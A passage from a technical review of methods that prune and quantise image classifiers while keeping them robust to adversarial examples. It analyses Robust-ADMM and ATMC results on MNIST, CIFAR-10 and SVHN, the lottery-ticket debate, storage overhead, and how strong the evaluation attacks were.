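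| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 72.80 / 37.67 | 71.93 / 39.00 | 16 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.52 / 38.01 | 8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 73.36 / 43.17 | 8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 | 16 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 | 16 |

The one exception among the 30 is MNIST pruning from w = 2 to w = 1. The w = 2 network had failed to train, and the pruned version stayed at 11.35%.

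The very large gaps all come from designs that failed completely when trained from scratch. Where the narrow network did train from scratch, pruning from the best starting width added between 0.7 and 3.6 points of robust accuracy. Pruning helped so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation, although each figure apparently comes from a single run.

Starting from a wider network does not always give higher robust accuracy after pruning. On MNIST, pruning to w = 1 gave 89.41% from w = 4, 92.16% from w = 8 and 87.79% from w = 16. For the ResNet, the starting width made almost no difference to the w = 1 result.

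Pruning the dense w = 16 ResNet to w = 1, a sixteenth of its width, lowered clean accuracy from 82.71% to 64.17% and robust accuracy from 49.31% to 37.99%. Pruning it to w = 4 removed about 94% of the parameters but lowered clean accuracy by only 3.9 points and robust accuracy by only 2.1 points.

Some lightly pruned networks were more robust than the dense networks they came from. On MNIST, pruning from width 16 to width 8 raised robust accuracy from 94.65% to 95.44%. Ye and colleagues suggest that sparsity reduces overfitting, which is worse in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The pruned network also had extra training, which could explain a gain of this size.

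Two further tests on MNIST make it less likely that the robustness of the pruned networks is an artefact of PGD. One used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also uses gradients but maximises a different loss. Under this attack, the network pruned from 8 to 1 had 92.33% robust accuracy at the L-infinity bound. The other pruned networks were within about a third of a percentage point of their PGD results, except for those pruned from 16 to 1 and 16 to 2, which were about 1.4 points higher.

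In the second test, Ye and colleagues created adversarial examples on the dense networks and fed them to nine pruned ones. Such transferred examples are usually weaker than a direct attack. If they are stronger, gradient masking is probably weakening the direct attack. Transferred examples were weaker in 26 of 27 combinations and stronger by only 0.07 points in the other. The paper reports no AutoAttack results because it predates that test.

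### Failed training or too little capacity

The w = 1 MNIST network more likely failed because of its training than because it lacked capacity, the cause Ye and colleagues first give. The network pruned from w = 8 to w = 1 has the same layers, yet it reaches 92.16% robust accuracy.

They come close to this view when they discuss overparameterisation, suggesting that wide networks converge well while narrow ones get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Pruning would then help because most of the training takes place in the wide network.

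Their study of initialisation methods supports this explanation more strongly than they acknowledge. It reports each accuracy as an average over ten runs of 300 epochs. With Kaiming normal initialisation (a standard way to scale random starting weights) and the Adam optimiser, one run in ten succeeded, and the averages were 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust. If the nine failed runs each scored 11.35%, the successful run must have reached about 94.7% clean and 88.1% robust accuracy. That robust accuracy is slightly higher than that of the network ADMM pruned from 16 to 1, and about four points lower than that of the network pruned from 8 to 1.

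Uniform initialisation with Adam was the most successful combination, with an average clean accuracy of 78.86%. At least eight of the ten runs must have avoided the failure at 11.35%, because seven perfect runs and three failed ones would average only 73.4%. Ye and colleagues call the accuracy in both cases much worse than that of the pruned networks. At least for Kaiming initialisation, they are comparing an average that includes many failed runs with the result of a single pruned network.

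The 80-point gap on MNIST mostly reflects how often training from scratch fails. Pruning from a wide network is more reliable, and with a well-chosen starting width it also gives somewhat better results than the best runs from scratch. The ResNet gap of 3.6 points at w = 1 is a better guide to the benefit of pruning when both approaches work. Ye and colleagues tried no other initialisations for LeNet on CIFAR-10, which also failed at w = 1.

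### The dispute over lottery tickets

The benefit of starting wide could come from the initial weights that the narrow network inherits. Frankle and Carbin had proposed this idea, the lottery ticket hypothesis, for ordinary training. They hypothesised that a large, randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match its accuracy when trained alone, but only if they start from their original initial weights. To find one, a researcher trains the large network, removes its smallest weights, resets the others to their initial values and trains them again.

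On MNIST, Ye and colleagues initialized narrow networks with weights from wider ones and trained them adversarially, without ADMM pruning. Six of the ten combinations stuck at 11.35% accuracy. In the abstract, they conclude that adversarial training alone cannot make a small network robust, even with inherited initial weights.

The other four combinations contradict that conclusion. The table compares their robust accuracy with that of networks trained from a random start and networks pruned with ADMM:

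| Widths | Random start (%) | Inherited start (%) | ADMM pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 11.35 | 90.19 | 93.93 |
| 8 to 4 | 91.38 | 94.66 | 94.27 |
| 16 to 4 | 91.38 | 91.63 | 94.77 |
| 16 to 8 | 93.51 | 95.49 | 95.44 |

Inherited weights beat a random start in all four cases and slightly outperformed ADMM in two. The 8-to-4 and 16-to-8 networks were more robust than the dense networks they came from, with clean accuracy at most 0.21 points lower. These two networks would count as winning tickets in an ordinary lottery ticket study.

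Several groups soon reported robust tickets. In *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks*, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) tested the lottery ticket hypothesis with adversarial training and found networks that were both sparse and robust. Wang and colleagues also report winning tickets under adversarial training, and they describe the networks Cosentino's group used as simple models.

Li and colleagues first reproduced the failure. They removed 80% of the weights of a small LeNet for MNIST, reset the rest and trained it adversarially. The network gave every image the same label, which left it with 11.42% accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with VGG-16, they found a winning ticket and concluded that the small network had lacked capacity.

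On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 tickets at 80% sparsity, trained for between 20 and 100 epochs, had robust accuracy of 44.49% to 45.73% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 44.78% for the full network after 100 epochs. The weights to keep were chosen from a network trained against a one-step attack. That network had only 0.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, yet its tickets did almost as well as those from a PGD-trained network, so at least at 80% sparsity, a good choice of weights does not have to come from a robust network.

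In a master's thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in an Adversarial Setting*, Gilles (2020) found subnetworks up to 96% smaller that matched the full network under adversarial training. Gilles reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. For a given architecture, the smallest matching subnetwork was about the same size with and without adversarial training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a robust network needs many more weights, although "matching" only means matching a dense network trained the same way.

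These groups explain the negative result of 2019 differently. Li and colleagues attribute it to the small network. Gilles argues that Ye and colleagues looked for subnetworks only at initialisation and should have looked early in training. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Wang and colleagues point to their own method, which repeatedly prunes single weights ranked across the whole network.

The pattern of failures fits the first explanation best, if "too small" means too small to train reliably. All four networks with inherited weights failed at w = 1, two of three failed at w = 2, and all three trained at w = 4 or 8. In the main MNIST results, training from a random start failed and succeeded at the same widths. Looking only at initialisation cannot fully explain the failures, because four of the networks trained successfully from their inherited initialisation, and Li and colleagues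 also reset their tickets to initial values.

Finding a robust ticket still requires training the wide network first, so the practical advice is still to start wide and prune. Pavlitska and colleagues also cite a study in which fine-tuning the pruned weights gave better robustness than resetting them to a winning ticket.

### ADMM against prune-then-fine-tune

A network trained from scratch cannot show whether ADMM is needed, because prune-then-fine-tune also starts from a wide robust network. In the appendix, Ye and colleagues apply this simpler method to their CIFAR-10 ResNets, with the same starting and target widths:

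| Widths | ADMM, clean / robust (%) | Prune-then-fine-tune, clean / robust (%) | ADMM's lead in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 64.53 / 37.90 | 64.39 / 38.05 | −0.15 |
| 4 to 1 | 64.36 / 37.78 | 62.49 / 36.77 | +1.01 |
| 8 to 1 | 64.52 / 38.01 | 60.40 / 37.05 | +0.96 |
| 16 to 1 | 64.17 / 37.99 | 60.26 / 36.18 | +1.81 |
| 4 to 2 | 73.21 / 43.14 | 73.47 / 43.09 | +0.05 |
| 8 to 2 | 73.36 / 43.17 | 72.52 / 43.34 | −0.17 |
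| 16 to 2 | 71.80 / 42.86 | 69.47 / 42.14 | +0.72 |
| 8 to 4 | 78.12 / 45.49 | 78.64 / 45.19 | +0.30 |
| 16 to 4 | 78.85 / 47.19 | 78.59 / 46.17 | +1.02 |
| 16 to 8 | 81.83 / 48.00 | 80.79 / 46.40 | +1.60 |

ADMM is ahead in eight of the ten pairs. Its average lead is 0.7 points in robust accuracy and 1.4 points in clean accuracy. Its largest lead in robust accuracy is 1.8 points, for pruning from 16 to 1, where it also leads by 3.9 points in clean accuracy.

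Ye and colleagues point out that ADMM does better when the starting and target widths are far apart. Its average lead in robust accuracy is 0.45 points when pruning halves the width, 0.6 at a quarter of the width, 0.8 at an eighth and 1.8 at a sixteenth, though the last figure comes from a single pair of widths. The starting width may matter just as much, since ADMM leads by an average of 1.3 points when pruning from w = 16 and 0.3 points when pruning from the narrower networks.

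A user who wants a w = 1 network can also choose the starting width. At w = 1, the best prune-then-fine-tune result is 38.05%, from w = 2, and the best ADMM result is 38.01%, from w = 8. At w = 2, the best results are 43.34% for prune-then-fine-tune and 43.17% for ADMM. For these two targets, ADMM has no advantage when the simpler method starts from a suitable width. Starting narrower also reduces the computation needed for the first round of training. For w = 4 and w = 8, the best ADMM results are still ahead, by 1.0 and 1.6 points.

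Differences this small need repeated runs to confirm, but Ye and colleagues give no spread for any of these results. The random choice of 10,000 test images alone gives each robust accuracy a standard error of about half a point. Testing both methods on the same images reduces this error in the difference between them, but randomness in training adds more uncertainty. The ten pairs are also not independent, because they come from only four starting widths. The lead of 1.8 points is probably more than noise, but the leads below half a point could easily be chance.

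Another weakness is that Ye and colleagues report each CIFAR-10 network at the checkpoint with the lowest average loss on clean and adversarial test images. Selecting on the test set makes every accuracy somewhat too high, and it may favour ADMM, since longer training offers more checkpoints to choose from. It also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. For example, the dense ResNet has slightly lower clean accuracy at w = 8 than at w = 4, but its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher.

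Ye and colleagues do not state in the appendix how long they fine-tuned the simpler method, so some of ADMM's average lead of 0.7 points may come from its extra round of adversarial training. The only other evidence against the simpler method is that it fails at high pruning rates on FashionMNIST, and they give no figures for this failure.

Other results suggest that the simpler method is hard to improve on at moderate sparsity. Wang and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in one step and retrained it adversarially. The dense network had 49.40% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255. Removing 90% of the weights in every layer reduced this to 46.76%, and removing the smallest 90% across the whole network reduced it to 47.09%. At this sparsity, a better choice of weights could gain only two or three points unless it made the sparse network more robust than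 the dense one.

### Single weights, columns and filters

Ye and colleagues also ran ADMM with all three kinds of projection, pruning VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from w = 16 to smaller sizes on CIFAR-10. Unstructured pruning preserved clean and robust accuracy best, followed by column pruning and then filter pruning. With unstructured pruning, both accuracies stayed almost constant as the target size fell.

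One would expect this ranking from the three projections, but the ambiguity over size may exaggerate the gaps. If every projection keeps a sixteenth of its own units in each layer, unstructured pruning from 16 to 1 leaves 1/16 of the parameters (93.75% sparsity), while filter pruning leaves only about 1/256 once the unused input channels are removed. The filter-pruned network with a parameter count similar to the unstructured one would be the one with w = 4, and the w = 4 ResNet lost only 2.1 points of robust accuracy.

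The paper does not make clear what share of weights was removed from the unstructured networks. If it was 93.75%, the flat accuracy curves show only that unstructured pruning works well at moderately high sparsity, and the experiments provide no evidence about 99% sparsity. If the unstructured networks instead had as few parameters as true w = 1 networks, the result would be much more impressive. Comparisons between these curves and later results at a stated sparsity are therefore uncertain.

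### Why a "concurrent" method counts as pruning after training

Ye and colleagues call their method concurrent adversarial training and weight pruning, but Piras and colleagues list it in their survey under pruning after training, alongside methods that simply prune and then fine-tune. They sort methods by when the pruning mask, which marks the weights to keep, takes effect relative to the network's main training. Robust-ADMM starts from a dense network that is already robust and fine-tunes the weights after the hard prune.

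The survey reserves "pruning during training" for methods that learn the mask and the weights together in a single run. These methods can restore one weight whenever they remove another, so the network meets its sparsity limit throughout training. Robust-ADMM doesn't fit this definition because the network under attack stays dense until the hard prune, even though its projected copy z is sparse from the first projection. Gilles misses this difference when describing the method as applying small amounts of pruning repeatedly over a training run.

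Each label is accurate in one sense. By "concurrent", Ye and colleagues mean that the adversarial loss and the sparsity limit act together during the ADMM stage. Their printed algorithm adds to the confusion because its inputs don't include a trained network, but in the appendix they describe their key result as pruning from a larger robust model. Anyone using the method therefore has to adversarially train the full-width network before ADMM begins.

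## ATMC: pruning, factorisation and quantisation under one constraint

Robust-ADMM uses its second copy of the weights to enforce sparsity. ATMC (adversarially trained model compression), another method from 2019, uses its second copy to enforce quantisation, which restricts the weights to a small set of values so each takes fewer bits to store. ATMC enforces sparsity by zeroing the smallest weights after every training step.

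The first version of this work, *Adversarially Trained Model Compression* (Gui, Yu and colleagues, February 2019), combined pruning with a factorisation of each layer. It did not use ADMM and left quantisation for future work. The final version, *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019), presented at NeurIPS, added a quantisation limit and used ADMM to handle it.

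### A layer as a product plus a correction

A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, with one row for each filter or output unit. ATMC builds this matrix from three others, W = UV + C, and limits all three:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
subject to: Σᵢ ( ‖Uᵢ‖₀ + ‖Vᵢ‖₀ + ‖Cᵢ‖₀ ) ≤ k
and: each Uᵢ, Vᵢ and Cᵢ has at most 2ᵇ different non-zero values

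Here θ contains the entries of all three matrices in every layer i, and ‖·‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries. By default, V and C have the same shape as W, and U is square.

Gui and colleagues keep U close to the identity matrix because they found this stabilises training. If U were exactly the identity, W would equal V + C, and the factorisation would gain nothing over ordinary pruning. Any gain comes from the off-diagonal entries of U. A non-zero entry in row 3 and column 7, for example, adds a multiple of row 7 of V to row 3 of W. Suppose two filters have the same 20 non-zero weights up to a scale factor. Ordinary pruning stores 40 numbers for them, while the factorised layer can store 20 in V and one in U, assuming the ones on the diagonal of U do not count towards k. If a few of the second filter's weights do not fit this scaling, C supplies the corrections.

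With a small k, whole columns of U and rows of V tend to become zero, which lowers the rank of the product UV. Gui and colleagues therefore do not constrain the rank directly and adjust only k.

The limit k applies to the whole network, so some layers can keep a larger share of their weights than others, whereas Robust-ADMM fixes a limit for each layer in advance. A single ranking of all the entries assumes that magnitudes are comparable across matrices, which is not generally true of the factors of a product. Doubling V and halving U leaves UV unchanged but moves the entries of V up the ranking and those of U down. Keeping U near the identity reduces the freedom to rescale in this way.

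The quantisation limit applies to each matrix separately. With b = 8, a matrix can have up to 256 different non-zero values, which need not be evenly spaced. A file can store the list of values once, followed by an 8-bit index for each non-zero weight. The limit covers only the weights, so activations keep their full precision.

### One iteration of the algorithm

ADMM gives the quantisation limit its own copy of the weights, z. The network's weights θ have to satisfy the sparsity limit, z has to satisfy the quantisation limit, and the constraint θ = z ties them together. Each iteration has four steps:

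1. Run PGD on the current batch to find the perturbed images x′.
2. θ ← Π_k [ θ − γ ∇ ( L(θ, x′, y) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖² ) ], where γ is the learning rate and Π_k keeps the k entries of largest magnitude.
3. z ← the nearest point to θ + u that satisfies the quantisation limit.
4. u ← u + θ − z

The second step is a projected gradient step. It ends with a projection, so the network that PGD attacks in the next iteration is already sparse. In Robust-ADMM, PGD attacks a dense network until the final hard prune.

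The third step is a clustering problem. It resembles k-means, the standard method for sorting numbers into groups and replacing each number with its group's mean, except that one group has the fixed value 0. For example, suppose b = 1, which allows two non-zero values, and θ + u has the entries 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and −1.2. The algorithm needs starting guesses for the two non-zero values, such as 0.5 and −1.

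- Assign every entry to the nearest value. The two zeros go to 0, −1.2 goes to −1, and the other three go to 0.5.
- Move each free value to the mean of its group. The 0.5 becomes 0.633 and the −1 becomes −1.2.
- Assign the entries again. Now 0.3 is closer to 0 than to 0.633, so it joins the zeros.
- Recompute the means. The group of 0.7 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.8, and another round of assignment changes nothing.

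The result is z = (0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, −1.2). Ordinary k-means with three free values would replace the first three entries with their mean, 0.1, and leave no zeros. Fixing one value at 0 preserves the sparsity and can also remove further weights, as it did with the 0.3.

If u was zero before this iteration, the dual step sets it to (0, 0, 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0). In the next training step, the penalty pulls the third weight towards zero with a gradient of 0.6ρ, twice what it would be without u. It also pushes the 0.7 up and the 0.9 down, towards their shared value of 0.8.

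### When ADMM has no effect

In this scheme, the dual variable does not help determine which weights are kept. If the sparsity projection has held a weight at zero from the start, its copy and its dual variable also stay at zero. A removed weight therefore cannot build up a score over several iterations, as it can in Robust-ADMM. It returns only if it grows past the smallest kept weight in a single gradient step.

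Gui and colleagues report two versions of the method, ATMC-32 and ATMC-8, named after the number of bits. With b = 32, each matrix can hold up to about 4.3 billion different values, far more than the number of weights in any of their networks. Every θ + u therefore satisfies the quantisation limit, and the third step gives z = θ + u. The dual step then sets u to u + θ − (θ + u) = 0. At the start of the next iteration, θ equals z and u is zero, so the gradient of the penalty is also zero. The method therefore reduces to projected gradient descent on the adversarial loss.

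ATMC-32 is therefore an ADMM method in name only, and is essentially the method in the February version. Its experiments test projected gradient descent and the UV + C structure. The commands that Gui and colleagues published with their code are consistent with this reading, since only the 8-bit command specifies a clustering algorithm.

### Baselines and results

Comparing ATMC-32 with two of its baselines can separate the effects of joint optimisation and factorisation. Both baselines start from a dense, adversarially trained network. One prunes the network and then fine-tunes it, while the other applies the projected gradient step to the ordinary weights W without factorising them.

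If projected gradient descent uses the full sparsity target from the beginning, its first projection is nearly the same as magnitude pruning. It becomes prune-then-fine-tune if later projections never change the set of kept weights. Any difference in accuracy between these two baselines must then come from weights that enter or leave the set, or from different training schedules.

The main CIFAR-10 experiments use a 34-layer ResNet with 21 million weights. For colour images, the default perturbation bound is 4/255, half the usual one, and training and testing both use seven PGD steps. An appendix repeats the CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255 and adds a 101-layer ResNet at 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy against PGD at these bounds, and its last two columns split ATMC-32's percentage-point lead over prune-then-fine-tune into two parts.

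| Network and bound | Sparsity | Prune-then-fine-tune | Projected gradient | ATMC-32 | ATMC-8 | Gain from projected gradient | Further gain with UV + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 8/255 | 99.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 48.1% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-34, 8/255 | 99.7% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 46.5% | 44.9% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-34, 8/255 | 99.9% | 34.0% | 35.3% | 36.1% | 35.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
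| ResNet-101, 4/255 | 99.5% | 59.6% | 61.2% | 62.2% | not reported | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-101, 4/255 | 99.9% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 44.8% | not reported | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, 4/255 | 99.92% | 32.5% | 40.2% | 43.5% | not reported | 7.7 | 3.2 |

Projected gradient descent accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain on ResNet-34 and two-thirds on ResNet-101. At extreme sparsity, ATMC-32's lead over prune-then-fine-tune is much larger on ResNet-101. At 99.92% sparsity, it leads by 10.9 points in robust accuracy and 15.1 points in clean accuracy (71.1% against 56.0%). On ResNet-34 at 99.9%, it leads by only 2.1 and 1.7 points, respectively.

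The gain from joint optimisation rises with sparsity on ResNet-101, but on ResNet-34 it is largest at 99.7% sparsity and smallest at 99.9%. The tests on the two networks also used different bounds, so network size is not the only difference between them.

In the NeurIPS (2019) reviews of *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, one reviewer doubted that the joint method was significantly better than adversarial training followed by pruning, calling their performance "almost the same", and asked for results on larger networks. The meta-reviewer accepted the paper and asked for the additional results in the final version. The ResNet-101 experiment was probably added in response. It is the strongest evidence for ATMC, but it covers only one large network at half the usual bound.

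### Is the gain due to joint optimisation?

The success of projected gradient descent is somewhat surprising, because Ye and colleagues reported that the same kind of method failed when they heavily pruned a small FashionMNIST network. The published command for projected gradient pruning uses a learning rate of 0.01. At that rate, a removed weight can displace a kept weight of size 0.01 only if the gradient of the loss with respect to the removed weight has a magnitude of at least 1. Displacement becomes harder as the learning rate falls.

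An optimiser with momentum would relax this condition, since it accumulates gradients over several steps, much as the dual variable does in Robust-ADMM. A large network also has many more removed weights that might return. These could explain the gain, but counting how many weights switched between removed and kept during training would give better evidence. If few did, the gain must come from something else.

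One possible explanation is how each method divides its remaining weights among layers. Projected gradient descent and ATMC use one limit for the whole network. Gui and colleagues write that their pruning baselines control model size in the same way as ATMC, which suggests that they also use a single limit, but they do not describe the baseline's ranking in detail. Piras and colleagues gained about seven points at 99% sparsity on ResNet-18 just by changing the layer budgets, so a uniform budget across layers in the baseline could explain all of the gains on ResNet-34.

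Training time is another possible explanation. The February version fine-tuned the pruned baseline until convergence but did not report the number of epochs. The published commands run projected gradient pruning for 200 epochs after dense training. It is unknown whether prune-then-fine-tune would have improved with a schedule of the same length and learning rate.

The smaller gain from factorisation is more clearly confounded by training time. According to the commands, ATMC-32 loads the finished projected-gradient network and trains it for another 200 epochs, so the two networks differ both in the UV + C structure and in the amount of sparse training, which is twice as long for ATMC-32. If the commands match the published experiments, a fair control would train the unfactorised network for the same extra 200 epochs.

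On ResNet-34, the further gain is 0.6 to 0.9 points, not much more than the sampling error of a single accuracy. The gains are all positive, but a small benefit from longer training could produce them. On ResNet-101, the gains of 2.1 and 3.2 points at the two highest sparsities are harder to attribute to longer training alone. Reusing rows of V may help most when very few weights remain.

Factorisation works much less well without sparse factors. In the February version, Gui and colleagues tested a low-rank baseline on CIFAR-10 that replaces each weight matrix with two smaller dense matrices. With about 1% of the original parameters, it had 69.1% clean accuracy and 48.5% robust accuracy, compared with 90.6% and 70.9% for ATMC. The attack was a three-step relative of PGD at ε = 0.06, which is weak for reasons explained below, but the 21.5-point gap in clean accuracy does not depend on it.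 That gap suggests that the UV + C structure is useful because of its sparsity, plus some sharing between filters, rather than its low rank.

### Quantisation during training or afterwards

ATMC-8 is the only version in which ADMM has any effect. On ResNet-34 at 8/255, ATMC-8's robust accuracy is 0.7 to 1.6 points below ATMC-32's, and about the same as that of 32-bit projected gradient descent at two of the three sparsities. ADMM is meant to limit the damage from quantisation here rather than raise accuracy, so the natural comparison is with a network quantised after training.

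Gui and colleagues make this comparison on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Their baseline trains ATMC-32 and then rounds its weights to 8 bits with a standard uniform quantiser, whose values are evenly spaced. The default bound for SVHN was 4/255.

| Sparsity on SVHN | ATMC-8, clean / robust | ATMC-32 quantised afterwards, clean / robust | ATMC-8's lead in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
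| 99% | 93.4% / 69.5% | 93.1% / 68.6% | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 77.5% / 40.3% | 72.4% / 35.3% | 5.0 |

Five points is a substantial difference at 99.9% sparsity, but the baseline changes both the type of quantiser and when quantisation happens. ATMC-8 places its values where the weights cluster. A uniform quantiser must cover the whole range in equal steps, so one unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for all the others.

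In the published commands, ATMC-8 also differs from the uniform baseline in its training. It loads a finished ATMC-32 network and trains it for 150 more epochs, while the baseline apparently gets no training after rounding. Isolating the benefit of ADMM would require clustering the weights of the trained ATMC-32 network, with the same fixed zero, and then fine-tuning it for 150 epochs without changing which cluster each weight belongs to. Gui and colleagues do not report such a test.

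Their February results also suggest that quantising after training can be nearly harmless. They rounded ATMC's CIFAR-10 networks to 8 bits with a uniform quantiser at six sparsities from 90% to 99.9%. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points and rose slightly at two of the sparsities. ATMC-8 later lost more on the same dataset, although the two sets of results used different attacks and bounds. But the same rounding significantly reduced both clean and robust accuracy in networks that were pruned and then fine-tuned. The accuracy lost by quantising afterwards evidently varies a great deal with the dataset and with how the network was pruned, so the SVHN result should not be taken as typical.

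### How small the networks are

Gui and colleagues calculate the size of a compressed network by multiplying its number of non-zero weights by the bits per weight. By this formula, a 32-bit network at 99.9% sparsity is 1,000 times smaller than the dense original, and an 8-bit network is 4,000 times smaller. The formula does not count the bits that record the positions of the non-zero weights, which a device also has to store.

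If a share p of the weights survives at random positions, the shortest possible record needs this many bits for each one:

[ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ] / p

For p = 0.001 this is 11.4 bits. The positions of the non-zero weights can be stored as the distance from each one to the next. The average distance is 1,000, which takes about 10 bits, and the variation in distances accounts for the rest. A surviving weight therefore needs 43.4 bits in the 32-bit network and 19.4 in the 8-bit network, so quantisation reduces the size by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 4. The total reduction is about 740 times at 32 bits and 1,650 times at 8 bits.

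Factorisation slightly increases the storage needed for the positions of non-zero weights, because U, V and C together have more entries than W. In a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and as many input channels as filters, they have about 2.1 times as many, so each position takes roughly one more bit for the same number of non-zero weights.

The lists of allowed values could add a larger storage overhead. A 34-layer network has 102 matrices, a U, V and C for each layer. At 99.9% sparsity, about 21,000 weights survive, an average of 206 per matrix, yet ATMC-8 allows each matrix 256 different values. Every weight in a matrix with 206 non-zero weights can therefore have its own value, in which case the quantisation limit has no effect and the list takes as much space as the unquantised weights. If the surviving weights were spread evenly across the matrices, 8-bit storage with 32-bit lists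 would save nothing. It saves space only in matrices where many more weights survive.

At 99.5% sparsity, each matrix keeps about 1,030 weights if they are spread evenly. A full list of values then adds about eight bits per weight, and quantisation reduces storage, including positions, by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.7. Storing the listed values in 16 bits would increase the saving. Sharing one list between several matrices would too, but it would impose a stricter limit than the one ATMC trains with.

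The same arithmetic applies to the SVHN comparison. The network in that test had 11 million weights, so about 11,000 remain at 99.9% sparsity. Fifteen layers with three matrices each could hold 11,520 different values. In a network at least that deep, ATMC-8 could leave most weights almost unquantised, while the uniform baseline had to round all of them. Part of ATMC-8's five-point lead may come from this looser limit on quantisation.

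There is still a good case for using fewer bits per weight. On ResNet-34 at 8/255, ATMC-8 has 44.9% robust accuracy at 99.7% sparsity, while ATMC-32 has 36.1% at 99.9%. By the published size formula, the 8-bit network is 25% smaller despite keeping three times as many weights. If the positions of the weights are counted, it is about 23% larger, which still seems worthwhile for an extra 8.8 points of robust accuracy. However, storing full lists of values could make it roughly twice as large as the 32-bit network. A quantiser that needs no long list, such as a uniform one, might be better at these sparsities if training can preserve the accuracy.

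### How strong the attacks were

Gui and colleagues tested ATMC against PGD, FGSM and WRM attacks, before AutoAttack existed. FGSM takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. WRM takes several steps and penalises the L2 size of the perturbation instead of limiting each pixel separately. All three attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they can all miss adversarial examples when gradient masking stops the gradient from pointing towards them.

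The February results show that such tests can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, an ATMC network that kept 10% of its parameters had 92.2% clean accuracy and 75.5% robust accuracy at ε = 0.06, or about 15/255. The dense network of Mądry and colleagues had only 45.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, even though that bound is much smaller. ATMC's test attack had only three steps and, in the printed algorithm, always started from the unmodified image. At all six sparsities, single-step FGSM fooled the network more often than the three-step attack did at the same bound. An iterative attack should normally do at least as well as a single-step one, so the three-step attack missed many adversarial examples.

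The February version also compared ATMC with small, efficient networks such as MobileNetV2, designed for phones. Adversarially trained MobileNetV2 reached 91.3% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy with 4.4 million parameters. ATMC slightly exceeded both accuracies with 2.1 million. All the networks faced the same weak attack, which may have overstated the robustness of some more than others, so the size comparison is more convincing for clean accuracy than for robust accuracy.

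The final version's results are more credible. ResNet-34 at 99.9% sparsity reaches 36.1% robust accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack with a bound of 8/255, whereas the February version reported 53.7% at nearly twice that bound. Seven steps are still few for a robustness test, and another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether ATMC would withstand 20 or more. The reviewer also asked whether the attack used random starting points to reduce the risk of gradient masking.

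A later experiment partly answers the reviewer's question. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied ATMC to a 38-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 PGD steps at 8/255. The compressed network had 83.8% clean accuracy and 43.0% robust accuracy, compared with 83.6% and 42.3% for the dense network. It needed 57 million multiplications per image, 28% fewer than the dense network's 79 million.

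Two members of Hu's group also worked on ATMC, so this is not an independent test. It is also limited evidence about high sparsity, because the network was only lightly compressed. The group's own method, which gives a network several exits so that it can stop early on easy images, reached almost identical accuracies with 58 million multiplications. When more than a quarter of the computation can be removed without any loss of robust accuracy, two quite different methods may reach the same result, and this test would not show which is better at 99% sparsity.

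The evidence for ATMC's absolute robustness is therefore weak, but its lead over the baselines could be real, since the same attacks were used on every method. Stronger attacks would lower every figure, though not necessarily by the same amount. Gui and colleagues also did not compare ATMC with Robust-ADMM, so their results do not show whether ADMM or projected gradient descent enforces sparsity better.

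### Joint pruning and quantisation since ATMC

Quantisation may affect robustness independently of pruning. Pavlitska and colleagues found mixed results for quantisation without adversarial training, but several studies in their review reported a benefit from combining quantisation with adversarial training. Some of those studies quantised activations, which ATMC leaves at full precision, so their results do not show how ATMC's weight quantisation will affect robustness.

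Little later work appears to both prune and quantise a network during ordinary adversarial training. The closest recent method, CACTUS (Xu and Singh, 2025, *Compression Aware Certified Training*), uses certified training, which aims for a mathematical guarantee of robustness. It trains one set of weights to work at several levels of compression. For each batch, it makes pruned copies of the current network and averages their losses with that of the full network. The gradient passes through each pruning mask back to the shared weights, and the masks change as the weights do.

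Rounding has no useful gradient, so Xu and Singh work with a bound on the rounding error instead. If the allowed values are q apart, rounding moves a weight by at most q/2. During training they find the most harmful change to the weights within a bound of this kind and train the network to withstand it. SAFE uses a similar inner maximum over the weights to find flat minima. ATMC instead pulls the weights towards one set of quantised values, so nothing in its training makes the network robust to a different quantiser.

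Xu and Singh also measure CACTUS's robustness differently, using certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the bound changes the model's correct prediction. They report that CACTUS had higher clean and certified accuracy than existing methods in most of the conditions they tested. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under PGD is an upper limit, so comparing these results with ATMC's PGD results can't show which method is more robust.

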